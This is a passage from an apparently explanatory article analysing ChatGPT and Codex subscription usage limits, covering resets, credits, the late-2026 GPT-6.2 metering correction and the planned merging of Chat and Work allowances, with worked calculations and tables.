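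OpenAI's multiples of Plus usage have also changed. In April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits of the new ChatGPT Pro*, Sottiaux said that the $100 plan offered at least ten times the usage of Plus and the $200 plan at least twenty times. Both figures included a temporary doubling until the end of May, after which they could fall to five and ten. If the $200 plan did fall to ten times Plus, its projection should be about $670, not $1,340.

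The cancelled cut is indirect evidence, but it fits a Pro 200 allowance of twenty times Plus better than one of ten times. When OpenAI planned to halve Pro 200, it still said that the plan included more usage than Pro 100. If Pro 100 was worth five times Plus in September, half of the old Pro 200 allowance must have been more than five times Plus, and the whole more than ten. On the same assumptions, the October increase would have raised Pro 100 to ten times Plus, or about $670 a week, and left long-standing Pro 200 subscribers at about $1,340.

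Pro subscribers can check this themselves. If the $200 plan's weekly allowance is twenty times that of Plus, work that would use up a week's allowance on Plus should move the Pro weekly gauge by about five percentage points.

The measurement also covers only one firm's use of Codex and no use of Chat. It dates from 27 September, before the October increase and about seven weeks before GPT-6.2, so it can't show how OpenAI meters the current models. FinOps LLM sells cost audits and advertises one on the same page, which gives it a reason to publish striking numbers about AI prices, though no obvious reason to overstate or understate the Plus allowance. The best reason to take the result seriously is that FinOps LLM describes its method in enough detail for other Codex users to repeat the calculation with their own records. A reasonable rough estimate of the old Plus allowance for Work and Codex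 is $67 a week at September's API prices.

### The size of the shared allowance, and whether Chat has a five-hour limit

OpenAI has not published the size of the shared allowance. Its notice gives no number of tokens, credits or messages, and no comparison with the old allowance. Keverenge noted the same on 25 November, and OpenAI's guide to Astra usage had no new figure on 5 December. Whether subscribers gain or lose depends largely on whether OpenAI enlarges the existing allowance when it adds Chat.

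OpenAI has also not said whether Chat will fall under the five-hour limit. According to the notice, subscribers will be able to see their "reset times" in the settings. The plural is consistent with a plan that has two windows, but also with several other arrangements.

TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* comes closest to showing whether Chat counts towards the five-hour limit. It reported on 1 December that ChatGPT and Codex now shared one allowance on Plus, Pro and Business, and that Plus subscribers were using up their five-hour quotas within minutes. If both statements are right, reasoning in Chat already counts towards the limit. But OpenAI's guide still listed separate limits for Chat four days later, and a user can use up a five-hour quota with Work or Codex alone. The article is therefore good evidence that Plus still had a five-hour limit in December, but weak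 evidence that the limit applied to Chat.

If OpenAI keeps the five-hour limit, it will probably cover Chat too on Plus and Business Standard. Sottiaux's reasons for bringing the limit back in August would also apply to Chat. Once Chat draws on the same weekly allowance, a casual user who accidentally uses it up loses more than before, because the slower Chat models stop working along with Work and Codex. It would also be odd for OpenAI to include Chat in the weekly allowance but not the five-hour limit.

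Under the five-hour limit, a subscriber who spent the morning asking long questions about contracts at Extra High could find Codex unavailable until the afternoon. The first reasoning question would start the five-hour period, even if the subscriber didn't open Codex until much later. Pro and Business Premium subscribers would have only the weekly limit, unless OpenAI ends their exemption from the five-hour limit.

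## Checking usage and what happens at the limit

OpenAI shows subscribers their allowance as a percentage. They can see how quickly it falls, but not how many tokens it contains.

### The Usage page

ChatGPT shows the remaining allowance, the reset times and any credit balance under Settings → Usage. The desktop app has a similar page called Usage & billing. People who use Codex in a terminal can enter /status during a session to check their usage. OpenAI says the Usage page will show one combined balance for ChatGPT and Codex after the merger.

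The percentage can be the share used or the share remaining, so OpenAI advises users to check the label. The reset time may be an estimate until the first request starts a new period.

Under Analytics, the desktop app shows a chart of usage by model. Some users also see a Top chats list, which they can sort by credits used. Each entry can show the chat's models, reasoning effort and speed, and its total includes credits used by subagents. The list covers only recent chats on that device. Each total covers the chat's whole lifetime, even if the user selects a shorter period for the charts, so a long-running chat may top the list even if it used almost no credits this week.

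These tools will be less useful after the merger unless OpenAI extends them. OpenAI says that on credit-based plans, the usage figures for individual chats cover Work and Codex but not regular Chat. If the same is true of Plus and Pro, a long Chat conversation at Extra High will lower the combined balance without appearing in those figures.

Subscribers without the list can note the percentage before and after a task, but this works only if nothing else is running. If Codex fixes a bug while Work drafts a report, the subscriber can see only their combined usage. TechRadar reported that users have asked OpenAI for more transparency about this. One contributor to *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, on OpenAI's community forum, wanted to know how much each Work task had used, and why.

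On personal plans, OpenAI's support staff can't investigate why someone reached a limit sooner than expected, according to OpenAI's usage guide. However, another help page invites users to contact Support if they believe OpenAI counted their usage incorrectly. Support can probably help when access does not return on time, but probably not when a task used more of the allowance than expected.

### Reading two percentages at once

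Plus and Business Standard subscribers have one percentage for their five-hour allowance and another for their weekly allowance. The allowance with the lower percentage does not always run out first, because one percent of the weekly allowance is much more usage than one percent of the five-hour allowance.

In August, a Plus subscriber complained in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* that they had reached the five-hour limit with about 84% of their weekly allowance unused. They had used at least one full five-hour allowance by then, so it was worth at most about 16% of the weekly one, unless the weekly allowance had renewed during that five-hour period. This is one person's figure, and OpenAI may have changed the ratio since.

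Suppose a full five-hour allowance equals 16% of the weekly allowance, and the page shows 50% remaining for the five hours and 10% for the week. The remaining five-hour allowance equals 8% of the weekly allowance, so the subscriber reaches the five-hour limit first, with 2% of the weekly allowance left. If the page showed 5% for the week instead, the subscriber would reach the weekly limit first, with about 19% of the five-hour allowance unused.

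Subscribers can measure their own ratio. If a long task lowers the five-hour percentage by 50 points and the weekly one by 8, the ratio is 8 ÷ 50, or 16%.

### What stops and what continues

OpenAI says that if the allowance runs out while Codex is working, Codex can continue the current turn, subject to fair-use limits. A turn is everything Codex does in response to one message, so it may include dozens of steps. Once the turn ends, the user has to wait or choose another way to continue.

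Users described different behavior in August, after the five-hour limit returned. One wrote in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* that their last request in each window usually failed with a message that they were out of Work usage. Another started a task with 28% of the five-hour allowance left, and Codex used all of it and stopped before finishing. These users had to use part of the next window to finish the same job.

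OpenAI has updated its help page since then, so Codex's behavior at the limit may have changed. Both accounts could also be true if the interrupted tasks ran into the fair-use limits, which OpenAI doesn't define. The rule names only Codex, and some of the complaints were about Work. It is safer not to start a long task in either product with little allowance left.

Subscribers who already have credits may not notice when they reach the limit. *Beyond rate limits*, by an OpenAI engineer (Cohen, 2026), describes a system that checks the included allowance first and then the credit balance, and can switch between them within a single request. Users aren't asked to confirm the switch, and OpenAI says they can't change this by saving an instruction that tells ChatGPT to ask first.

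OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* describes another fallback for some Plus and Pro subscribers. When their regular allowance runs out, they can keep using Work or Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that then has its own allowance. OpenAI chooses which accounts get the reserve and doesn't offer it on Business.

Luna can't always take over an unfinished job. In the forum thread *New “Luna Reserve” in Codex after hitting the 5-hour limit*, a user reported that Luna could not inspect a browser tab. Support said this was probably because Luna lacked a browser capability that larger models had. The user also couldn't start a new task in Work on the web, although it showed about 90% of the reserve remaining, but could still start tasks in the desktop version of Codex.

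### Whether Chat switches to Instant

According to a report relayed by AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026), Chat conversations under the new arrangement move to Instant when the allowance runs out, though ChatGPT may still choose a stronger model for work that needs a lot of reasoning.

OpenAI exempts Instant from the allowance, but its notice doesn't mention switching users to it automatically when they reach the limit, so they may have to select Instant themselves.

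The claim about stronger models is doubtful. These models draw on the shared allowance, which has run out by then, and OpenAI has not promised free use of them beyond it. On Plus and Pro, the web version also lacks the setting that lets ChatGPT move from Instant to a higher thinking level. The claim may be based on how Auto normally chooses a model, on the assumption that it works the same way at the limit.

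### Waiting or upgrading

Waiting for a limit to reset costs nothing. It takes less than five hours at the five-hour limit but can take days at the weekly limit. Switching to a model that uses less of the allowance makes the remainder last longer, but it doesn't help once a shared allowance is empty.

Moving from Plus to the $100 Pro plan gives a larger weekly allowance and removes the five-hour limit. It costs $80 more a month, so it makes more sense for someone who runs out most weeks than for someone with one unfinished task. OpenAI offers upgrading as a way to keep working after reaching the limit, which suggests that the extra usage is available immediately. Its usage guide doesn't explain how OpenAI treats the part of the weekly allowance already used before the upgrade.

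### Free and paid resets

OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes three kinds of one-time reset. An automatic reset is free, and OpenAI applies it to everyone an offer covers. A banked reset is also free, but the subscriber saves it and chooses when to use it before it expires. A purchased reset takes effect as soon as the subscriber pays.

OpenAI gives free resets at its discretion. During the delayed launch of GPT-6 Astra, it gave eligible Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one banked reset on 3 September and another on 4 September. It then applied an automatic reset on 7 September. Faisal reported that paid accounts would get another automatic reset on 2 December. Subscribers can also earn banked resets through some referral offers.

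To use a banked reset, the subscriber selects it on the Usage page in the desktop app or on the web, or enters /usage in the terminal version of Codex. The mobile app doesn't have this option. At least one of the allowances the reset covers must be below 80%. A full reset restores both the five-hour and weekly allowances to 100% on Plus and Business Standard, and the weekly allowance on the Pro plans.

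A reset can also move the weekly renewal. In OpenAI's example, a week due to end on Friday restarts on Tuesday, so the next renewal is the following Tuesday instead of that Friday.

A banked reset is therefore most useful when the weekly allowance is nearly used up and its renewal is still far off. It is a poor choice when only the five-hour limit has been reached, because someone with 84% of the weekly allowance left would regain only 16 percentage points and save a few hours of waiting.

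Resets are not cumulative. If an automatic reset arrives half an hour after a subscriber uses a banked one, the allowance returns to 100%, not 200%, and OpenAI does not give the banked reset back. It also does not replace banked resets that have expired or that the subscriber used by accident.

Some Plus and Pro subscribers can buy a reset, depending on their account and billing country. According to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*, a reset restores both allowances immediately, even if the subscriber still has usage left. The new week starts with the next request in Work or Codex. The price appears at checkout, and OpenAI generally gives no refunds.

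OpenAI says a purchased reset brings the normal weekly allowance forward and is not a separate entitlement. A reset is therefore worth more with six days left in the week, when it saves a six-day wait, than with one day left.

These rules cover the existing Work and Codex allowance. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that resets will also restore access to the slower models in Chat, but they presumably will if Chat draws on the same allowance.

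### Buying credits

Credits pay for usage beyond the plan. They don't change when the weekly allowance renews or give access to models the plan lacks. OpenAI's help page for personal plans doesn't list a price per credit, but buyers see the quantity, price and total before they pay.

Usage always draws on the included allowance before credits. Credits can cover further use after either limit is reached, as Mendes reported, and this can be expensive for Plus subscribers. Someone who reaches the five-hour limit at 10:30 and keeps working may spend credits on tasks that the plan would cover again at 14:00.

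Credits work in Codex, Work and the add-ons for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and in some partner tools if the subscriber allows it. Ordinary Chat isn't listed, and OpenAI warns on its Pro plans page that credits don't provide extra usage for every ChatGPT model or feature. If OpenAI keeps this rule after the merger, a subscriber with credits could keep programming in Codex but not ask Chat a question at High. That distinction seems hard to maintain once Chat and Work are the same mode, so OpenAI may extend credits to both.

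Credits expire 12 months after purchase, or after 180 days for purchases made in Japan after 13 November 2026. Subscribers can't transfer them, and they are normally non-refundable, except in cases such as billing errors and unauthorised use.

Automatic reload buys enough credits to reach a target balance whenever the balance drops below a minimum that the subscriber chooses. In OpenAI's example, the minimum is 100 credits, the target is 500 and the balance is 40, so turning on the feature triggers an immediate purchase of 460 credits. A monthly maximum can limit these purchases, but it doesn't apply to credits that the subscriber buys manually.

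The balance can become negative if several tasks run at once, because a task may start while there are credits left and finish after the others have used them. Cohen wrote in February that OpenAI automatically refunded usage beyond the balance when an accounting delay caused it. According to the current help page, however, the next purchase may first pay off the negative balance. That page is newer, so subscribers who run several agents should not count on a refund.

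### Who controls spending on Business

On Business, each member's seat has its own included usage, but the whole workspace shares one credit balance. Only workspace owners can buy credits or manage automatic reload, according to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*. A member who reaches a limit can wait or use a banked reset if they have one. Business accounts can't buy resets, so members depend on an owner for anything else.

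Owners and administrators can set a monthly credit limit for each type of seat. They can also set a limit for a particular person, which overrides the seat limit. For example, a company could allow 200 credits for every Standard seat and 2,000 for its one full-time developer. These limits apply only to credits, so they don't reduce anyone's included usage.

There are no limits by default, and automatic reload has no monthly maximum if the owner leaves that field blank. Without either cap, one member's long agent tasks could empty the shared balance and trigger further purchases. An owner who turns on automatic reload should therefore set the monthly maximum at the same time.

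An owner can also move a member from a Standard to a Premium seat, which changes the included usage but doesn't create a separate credit balance.

### An example with two days left

Suppose a Plus subscriber with no credits is using Codex to rewrite a website's payment page. The weekly allowance runs out at 15:00 on Wednesday, and the next one is due at 15:00 on Friday. Codex may finish its current turn, but some tests still fail. Until Friday, Instant can explain an error message, but it can't take over the work in Codex.

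| Option | Usage before Friday | Next weekly renewal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Instant only | Friday | None |
| Use a banked reset | Full allowance, to last a week | Following Wednesday | One saved reset |
| Buy a reset | Full allowance, to last a week | Following Wednesday | Price at checkout |
| Buy credits | As much as the credits cover | Friday | Depends on the tokens used |
| Move to Pro 100 | Larger allowance | Shown on the Usage page | $80 more a month |

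The reset dates apply if the subscriber goes straight back to work. If the remaining repairs amount to ten typical Codex tasks with GPT-6.2 Sol, they will use 20 to 150 credits, based on OpenAI's estimate of 2 to 15 per task. The subscriber still gets a new allowance on Friday and keeps any leftover credits.

A reset with two days left brings the next allowance and later renewals forward by two days. Someone who uses up the allowance every week gains two-sevenths of a week's usage, worth about $19 at API prices based on FinOps LLM's September estimate of $67 a week. With six days left, a reset would be worth about $57.

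Credits are therefore probably the better purchase for a small repair, as long as they cost less at checkout than a reset. A banked reset is better kept for a week when the subscriber runs out earlier, unless it is about to expire or they need a lot of usage before Friday.

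## The GPT-6.2 counting error and reports of fast depletion

In late November 2026, the same tasks in Work and Codex began to use more of subscribers' allowances because OpenAI had corrected a counting error. For about a week, it had undercounted most users' GPT-6.2 usage. The increase was unrelated to the merging of Chat and Work.

### The email and Sottiaux's post

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrived in Work and Codex on 17 November. At about 3:00 UTC on 25 November, OpenAI sent subscribers a four-sentence email with the subject "An update to Codex usage". In *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, Gupta (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that some requests with the two models had "used less of your allowance than intended, including in Ultrafast mode". OpenAI warned that subscribers might reach their limits sooner and said prices were not changing. It gave no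 figures and did not say whether it would charge for the usage it had missed.

Thibault Sottiaux wrote on X that OpenAI had mistakenly discounted GPT-6.2 usage for most users at launch and would not charge them for the difference. Sottiaux said that after the fix, "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". Compared with the week before, users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol. Other models were unaffected. OpenAI has described the cause only as a billing mistake.

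Sottiaux almost certainly posted this on 25 November, California time, though reports disagree on the date. *오픈AI, 과금 실수에 차액 청구는 접었지만 Astra 한도는 40% 더 빨리 닳는다* (송, 2026) gives 26 November. *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) gives "Wednesday, November 26", but that Wednesday was the 25th. On the afternoon of 25 November, European time, Gupta still called the email OpenAI's only statement. TechRadar published *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) before 4 a.m. on 26 November, California time.

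People confuse the correction with the merger partly because of the timing. OpenAI began testing the merged version with a few Pro users on 24 November, and the email went out that evening, California time.

As an apology, OpenAI gave every subscriber on Go, Plus, Pro and Business one banked reset. Go subscribers can use GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex, and their reset restores a monthly limit. Free users can't use the two models, so the correction didn't affect them.

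Codex can use a banked reset when the user asks for it or confirms it in a conversation. Subscribers who want to save their reset can turn this off, so that only the manual controls work. OpenAI's *How banked Codex resets work* explains how to change the setting.

### What "40% faster" means

There are two ways to read Sottiaux's figures. If OpenAI now deducts usage 1.4 times as fast, a task that used 10% of an allowance in launch week uses 14%, and the allowance covers

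1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71, or 71% of the earlier work.

If users instead reach the limit in 40% less time, the allowance covers only 60% of the earlier work, so each task must use 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much of it as before.

| Model | Meaning of "faster" | Usage per task, compared with launch week | Work that the allowance covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 40% higher speed | 1.4 times | 71% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 40% less time | 1.67 times | 60% |
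| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25% higher speed | 1.25 times | 80% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25% less time | 1.33 times | 75% |

Sottiaux's wording supports the higher speed. An allowance used 40% faster lasts about 71% as long, not 60%. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that Barlow also distinguished reaching a limit 40% faster from a 40% cut. The business site Startup Fortune, whose calculation 송 relays, considered the higher speed more likely but could not confirm it because OpenAI has not published the rates before and after the fix.

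The German article *OpenAI: Astra und Sol zählten falsch, Limits sinken* (2026), by Schock, mixes two different measures. Its short description says the allowance lasts 40% less time with Astra, while its text says users reach the limit 40% faster.

The better estimates are 71% and 80%, because Sottiaux's figures describe how fast people reach their limits, not how large the discount was. The one argument for the less generous reading is that it makes the mistaken discounts exactly 40% and 25%. Under the reading used here, charging 1.4 times as much reverses a discount of 28.6%, which is an odd number for anyone to have entered by mistake. But Sottiaux's figures may be rounded averages over many users, so the actual discount may not have been exactly 28.6%.

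The effect on each subscriber depends on their mix of models. Someone who used half of their launch-week allowance on Astra and half on Sol now needs 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.325 times as much for the same work, so the allowance covers about 75% of it. If the other half went to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had counted correctly, the allowance covers 83%. Sottiaux also wrote that the discount applied to *most* users, so a minority presumably had their usage counted at the full rate from the start and should notice no change.

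In the first week, the correction affected only the allowance people had left, because OpenAI did not recount what they had already used. Gupta describes a British subscriber who had paid £500 for a Pro plan and was four days from the weekly renewal when the email arrived. If half the weekly allowance remained and all of it went to Astra, that week would still have covered about 86% of the work possible at the discounted rate. The figure would have dropped to 71% in the next full week.

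Some users called a single reset a thin apology. Someone who would have done 100 Astra tasks a week at the discounted rate loses 29 of them to the correction, and a reset adds at most 71. The reset therefore makes up for about two and a half weeks of the reduction in Astra tasks, or four weeks for Sol.

### How the corrected rates compare with older models

Launch week is a poor baseline because subscribers were getting more usage than OpenAI intended. Sottiaux said that an allowance still lasts longer with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol than it did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 计费出错，Astra 消耗速度加快 40%、Sol 加快 25%*).

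For Astra, the published credit rates support this. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output rates are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. If included usage follows the credit rates and a task needs the same number of tokens, an allowance that covered 100 tasks with the old model covers 125 with the new one. In launch week it would have covered 175. A subscriber who switched models on 17 November would have seen a large improvement and lost most of it a week later, but would still have been better off than in October.

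The claim is harder to check for Sol. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same input and output rates as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the allowance lasts longer only if the new model needs fewer tokens or can use more cached input, which is charged at a low rate.

Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 needs fewer tokens. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compared each model's token use with that of its opponents, using data from Agent Duel, a system in which models compete on the same real tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were fairly typical. Both GPT-6.2 models reasoned much less than their opponents and generated fewer output tokens.

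This supports Sottiaux's point about usage, but using fewer tokens doesn't mean the work is better. Sottiaux also said the models give better results, whereas micjm says they were poorly received and suspects that OpenAI tuned them to save money. The token saving may disappear if a subscriber has to ask for a second attempt because the first was too hasty.

The correction matters more for teams that planned their spending around the launch. Startup Fortune warned against using the first days after 17 November to forecast costs. A company that tested Astra that week and decided five seats were enough would need seven for the same work at the corrected rate. OpenAI's developer prices are separate from subscription allowances, so forecasts based on them don't have this problem.

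### A quarter of the allowance in seven minutes

The main example in TechRadar's report of 1 December was a Plus subscriber on Reddit who had lost 25% of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that rate, the whole allowance would last 28 minutes.

TechRadar blamed this mostly on a change in how OpenAI calculates usage, and described both the GPT-6.2 correction and the shared allowance. But the user probably didn't have the shared allowance yet, because OpenAI was still testing it only with Pro subscribers at the end of November. Even if the user had been in the test, seven minutes of Codex would have used the same share of the allowance whether or not Chat also drew on it, unless OpenAI had changed the allowance's size.

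The correction explains at most part of the loss. At the launch-week rate, the same seven minutes would have used about 18% instead of 25% if the user was running Astra, or 20% if the user was running Sol. The five-hour allowance would then have lasted 39 minutes with Astra or 35 with Sol, instead of 28, which would still have felt very short. If the user was running any other model, the correction made no difference.

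The article's summary of the post omits the model and the task, which matter far more. A single demanding message with GPT-6 Astra can use 20% of the allowance, so one of these and a short follow-up would be enough. With GPT-6 Sol, the most demanding messages use about 7% each, so a subscriber would need about four.

A rough calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. FinOps LLM valued a week of Plus at about $67 in September, and one user's figures from August suggest that a five-hour allowance is at most 16% of the weekly one. That makes the five-hour allowance worth up to $10.70 at API prices, and a quarter of it up to $2.70. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an agent would use $2.70 by reading 200,000 new tokens and generating 27,000. An agent working on a large code base could plausibly do this in seven minutes. The same job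 with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about 67 cents, or 6% of the five-hour allowance. The $67 and 16% figures are old and each comes from a single source, but the gap between 25% and 6% is much larger than any difference the correction could cause.

Subscribers also reported fast depletion long before either change. In April, a contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Understanding the New Codex Limit System After the April 9 Update* estimated that Plus allowed about 40 minutes of reasoning with GPT-5.4 per five-hour window, or 2.5% of the allowance per minute. The same person estimated 8% per minute on Business. At those rates, seven minutes would have used 17.5% of the allowance on Plus and 56% on Business. These are one user's estimates for a different model, but they make the December figure look less unusual.

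A fault is also possible, since several have occurred this year. By May, OpenAI had acknowledged on its status page that a problem was making Codex usage run down faster than expected. In June, Sottiaux's team found Codex doing more background work than intended and reset everyone's limits, according to the Business Insider report that 송 cites through Startup Fortune. A notice from around July attributed some complaints to OpenAI's fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly limited certain accounts, so those users may not have used much at all.

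### How to tell the correction from the merger

Faisal (2026) treats the two changes separately in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*, and subscribers can do the same when reviewing their own usage.

| | Counting correction | Merger of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | By 25 November | December, with no exact date |
| Plans | Go, Plus, Pro, Business | Plus, Pro, Business |
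| Usage affected | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work and Codex | Chat, except Instant |
| Effect on the allowance | GPT-6.2 tasks use more than in launch week | Chat starts to use it |

A version of Sol has also powered ordinary Chat on the paid plans since 23 November. Sottiaux mentioned only plan allowances, and 송 notes that this leaves open whether Chat's message limits changed. A limit that counts messages would not normally depend on how OpenAI weights tokens, so the correction probably did not affect Chat's limits.

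The simplest test is to stop all tasks in Work and Codex, note the percentage on the Usage page, and ask Chat a demanding question at High, such as one about a long document. If the percentage falls, Chat is drawing on the shared allowance. A short question may use too little to change the displayed percentage. Instant won't work for this test because it doesn't count in either case.

Testing for the correction requires a usage record from between 17 and 24 November. If a particular kind of Codex task used 10 points of the five-hour allowance with Astra then and uses about 14 now, the correction accounts for the whole difference. Agents rarely use the same number of tokens twice, so an average over several tasks is more reliable than a single result. Users without such a record can't measure the correction directly, but if an older model such as GPT-6 Luna also seems to use far more than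 before, the cause must be something else.

After the merger, both effects will appear in the same weekly percentage. If the size of the allowance stays the same, then

weekly use = 1.4 × Astra + 1.25 × Sol + other models + Chat,

where Astra and Sol stand for the percentage points that the same GPT-6.2 work used in launch week. Suppose a subscriber used 30 points on Astra, 20 on Sol and 10 on other models, 60 in all. The correction raises this to 42 + 25 + 10 = 77. If their reasoning in Chat then uses another 15 points, the total is 92. In this example the correction costs 17 points and the merger 15, although the subscriber would see only that a week's work had gone from 60% to 92%.

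OpenAI may also change the size of the allowance when it adds Chat. Subscribers could detect this by running the same Codex task before and after the merger, with the same model, reasoning level and speed. If the allowance became 20% larger, a task that had used 14 points would use about 12, and the 92 points would become 77. OpenAI says the display can take a short time to update after a reset, so anyone who uses one between the two runs would need to wait a little before noting the new percentage.

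## Decrypt's report that subscribers may get less, and OpenAI's position

On 25 November 2026 Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers could get much less under the shared allowance. The same day, OpenAI told TechCrunch that most users would not notice a difference, though a few of the heaviest might reach their limits sooner. Both claims can be true, because Decrypt was describing the size of the allowance and OpenAI was describing how many people would be affected.

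### Decrypt's argument

The argument starts from the point that once conversation and coding share an allowance, using one leaves less for the other. Banasiak (2026) also points this out in *ChatGPT zmienia zasady. Gorsze limity nawet dla płacących*.

Whether subscribers get less depends on the size of the shared allowance, which OpenAI has not published. If OpenAI added the old allowances together in full, subscribers could use Chat and Codex as much as before, or use what they had left over from Chat for Codex. According to AiSeek, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, Decrypt asked OpenAI whether customers would keep the combined allowances or get less for the same monthly price. OpenAI had not replied when Decrypt published its article.

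OpenAI's silence is consistent with a cut but is weak evidence of one. The company had only just begun testing the merged version and may not have settled on a total. But it had announced the change more than three weeks earlier, and it could easily have reassured people by promising to add the allowances in full.

Decrypt also cited an estimate that a Plus subscriber might get as few as five messages with GPT-6 Astra in five hours, and noted that OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan costs $500 a month. The estimate is the low end of the range in OpenAI's usage guide and covers Work and Codex before the merger, so it doesn't show how much usage subscribers lose in the merger.

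### OpenAI's forecast

OpenAI says on its Help Center page that it expects most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than they do now. A spokesperson repeated this to TechCrunch and added that, in the article's words, "a small fraction of its heaviest users may hit their limits sooner". Ammon News, a Jordanian site, reposted the article as *OpenAI says heavy ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner*. The article confusingly describes OpenAI's expectation as most users not facing "more frequent usage resets". OpenAI means more frequent waits, since a reset restores the allowance and more frequent resets would benefit users.

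OpenAI has records of every subscriber's usage, so it is better placed than anyone else to make this forecast. But it hasn't defined its heaviest users or said how small the fraction is.

The Help Center's wording also leaves out one kind of loss that the spokesperson's word "sooner" covers. On a plan with only a weekly limit, a subscriber normally runs out at most once a week. Someone who used to run out on Friday and now runs out on Wednesday waits as often as before, but two days longer each time.

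### Four subscribers and three possible totals

Suppose a plan includes 40 units a week for reasoning in Chat and 60 for Work and Codex. The units are invented, and each takes the same amount of computing. The table shows how four subscribers would do if they kept their habits and OpenAI replaced the separate limits with a shared total of 100, 80 or 60 units.

| Subscriber | Chat | Work and Codex | Total use | Shared total of 100 | Shared total of 80 | Shared total of 60 |
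|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 left | 50 left | 30 left |
| Programmer | 5 | 60 | 65 | 35 left | 15 left | 5 short |
| Writer | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 left | 30 left | 10 left |
| Heavy user of both | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 left | 20 short | 40 short |

If the shared total is 100 units, nobody loses. At 80, only the heavy user of both Chat and Codex loses, and at 60 the programmer is also slightly short. A subscriber loses only if their total use exceeds the shared total, however they divide that use between the two products.

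The writer gains the most flexibility. Under separate limits, they ran out of Chat after 40 units but had 50 units in Work and Codex that they didn't need. With a shared total of 80, they could use 70 units in Chat. Even with a total of 60, which is 40% less than the original plan, they could use 50 units in Chat and would be better off than before.

The programmer gains if the total is above 65 units. With 80 units, they could use 75 in Codex instead of 60, but with 60, they would have only 55 left for Codex after their few questions in Chat. The occasional user never reached either limit and would notice no difference.

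### How both claims can be true

Two of these four subscribers get less when the total is 60, which would contradict OpenAI's forecast if real subscribers were divided equally among the four types. But most real subscribers are probably much closer to the occasional user. Suppose a plan has 1,000 subscribers, of whom 900 are occasional users, 50 are programmers, 40 are writers and 10 are heavy users of both.

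| Shared total | Cut in the maximum | Subscribers who lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None |
| 80 | 20% | 10 |
| 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 30 | 70% | 100 |

If the shared total is 80, OpenAI's forecast is correct, because 99% of subscribers can work as before. Decrypt's concern is also justified, because everyone pays the same price for a lower maximum. Even a 70% cut would leave nine out of ten subscribers with enough, so a forecast about "most users" is compatible with almost any total.

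The spokesperson's remark about the heaviest users is more informative, and it supports Decrypt. If OpenAI added the old allowances in full and counted every task as before, nobody who kept their old habits could run out sooner. OpenAI expects some people to run out sooner. For them, either the shared allowance will be smaller than the old allowances combined, or OpenAI will count some of their usage differently. A more innocent explanation is that subscribers will use the new flexibility to do more in Codex and then run out of reasoning in Chat earlier than before. But that would be their own choice, and it seems an odd thing for a company to warn about.

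### What Chat's limits might be worth

OpenAI can't just add up the old allowances, because they are in different units. A Business Standard seat, for example, includes 15 GPT-6 Pro messages a month in Chat, which OpenAI counts separately from usage in Work and Codex. To combine the two, OpenAI has to decide how many tokens a message is worth.

A rough calculation for Plus assumes that an average reasoning message in Chat has 2,000 tokens of new input, 10,000 tokens of cached history and 1,500 tokens of output. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, that message would use 0.5 credits, or about 2 cents at the prices OpenAI charges developers. In September, FinOps LLM valued a week of Work and Codex on Plus at about $67.

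| Reasoning messages in Chat per week | Value | Share of a $67 allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (20 a day) | $2.80 | 4% |
| 700 (100 a day) | $14 | 21% |
| 3,000 (the limit reported in spring) | $60 | 90% |

If OpenAI added nothing to the allowance for Chat, someone who asks 20 questions a day would have 4% less for Codex, which most people would hardly notice. But the most a subscriber could use in theory would fall by 47%, from $127 to $67. By that measure Decrypt's "much less" would be accurate, although hardly anyone sends 3,000 reasoning messages a week and also uses up their Codex allowance.

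The result depends heavily on the length of the reasoning. With 10,000 output tokens per message instead of 1,500, the 20 questions a day would use 22% of the allowance. The $67 and the 3,000 messages are also old figures for older models, so the table is useful for comparing light and heavy use but not for predicting anyone's limit.

### If Chat has a five-hour limit

If OpenAI extends the five-hour limit on Plus and Business Standard to Chat, even subscribers with plenty of weekly allowance may have to wait.

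Suppose the weekly total is 100 units, so nobody in the example loses over the week, and the five-hour limit, which until now has applied only to Work and Codex, is 15. On Monday morning, the occasional user has Work make a presentation, which takes 12 units, and then asks Chat questions about it that take another 5. Under the old rules only the 12 units counted towards the limit, so they could finish. Now the questions count too, so they reach the limit with 2 units' worth of questions still to ask, even though they have 85 units left for the week.

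If the writer spreads their 40 units of Chat evenly over five days, they use 8 a day and never reach the limit. If they do all the work on one day, starting at 9:00, they can use 15 units and then have to wait until 14:00. They can then use another 15, but have to wait until 19:00 to use the last 10.

A five-hour limit on Chat would therefore be much more likely to prove OpenAI's forecast wrong than a moderately smaller weekly total would. The five-hour limit can make people wait several times a week, and it affects those who work in bursts, even if they use little overall.

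### What subscribers object to

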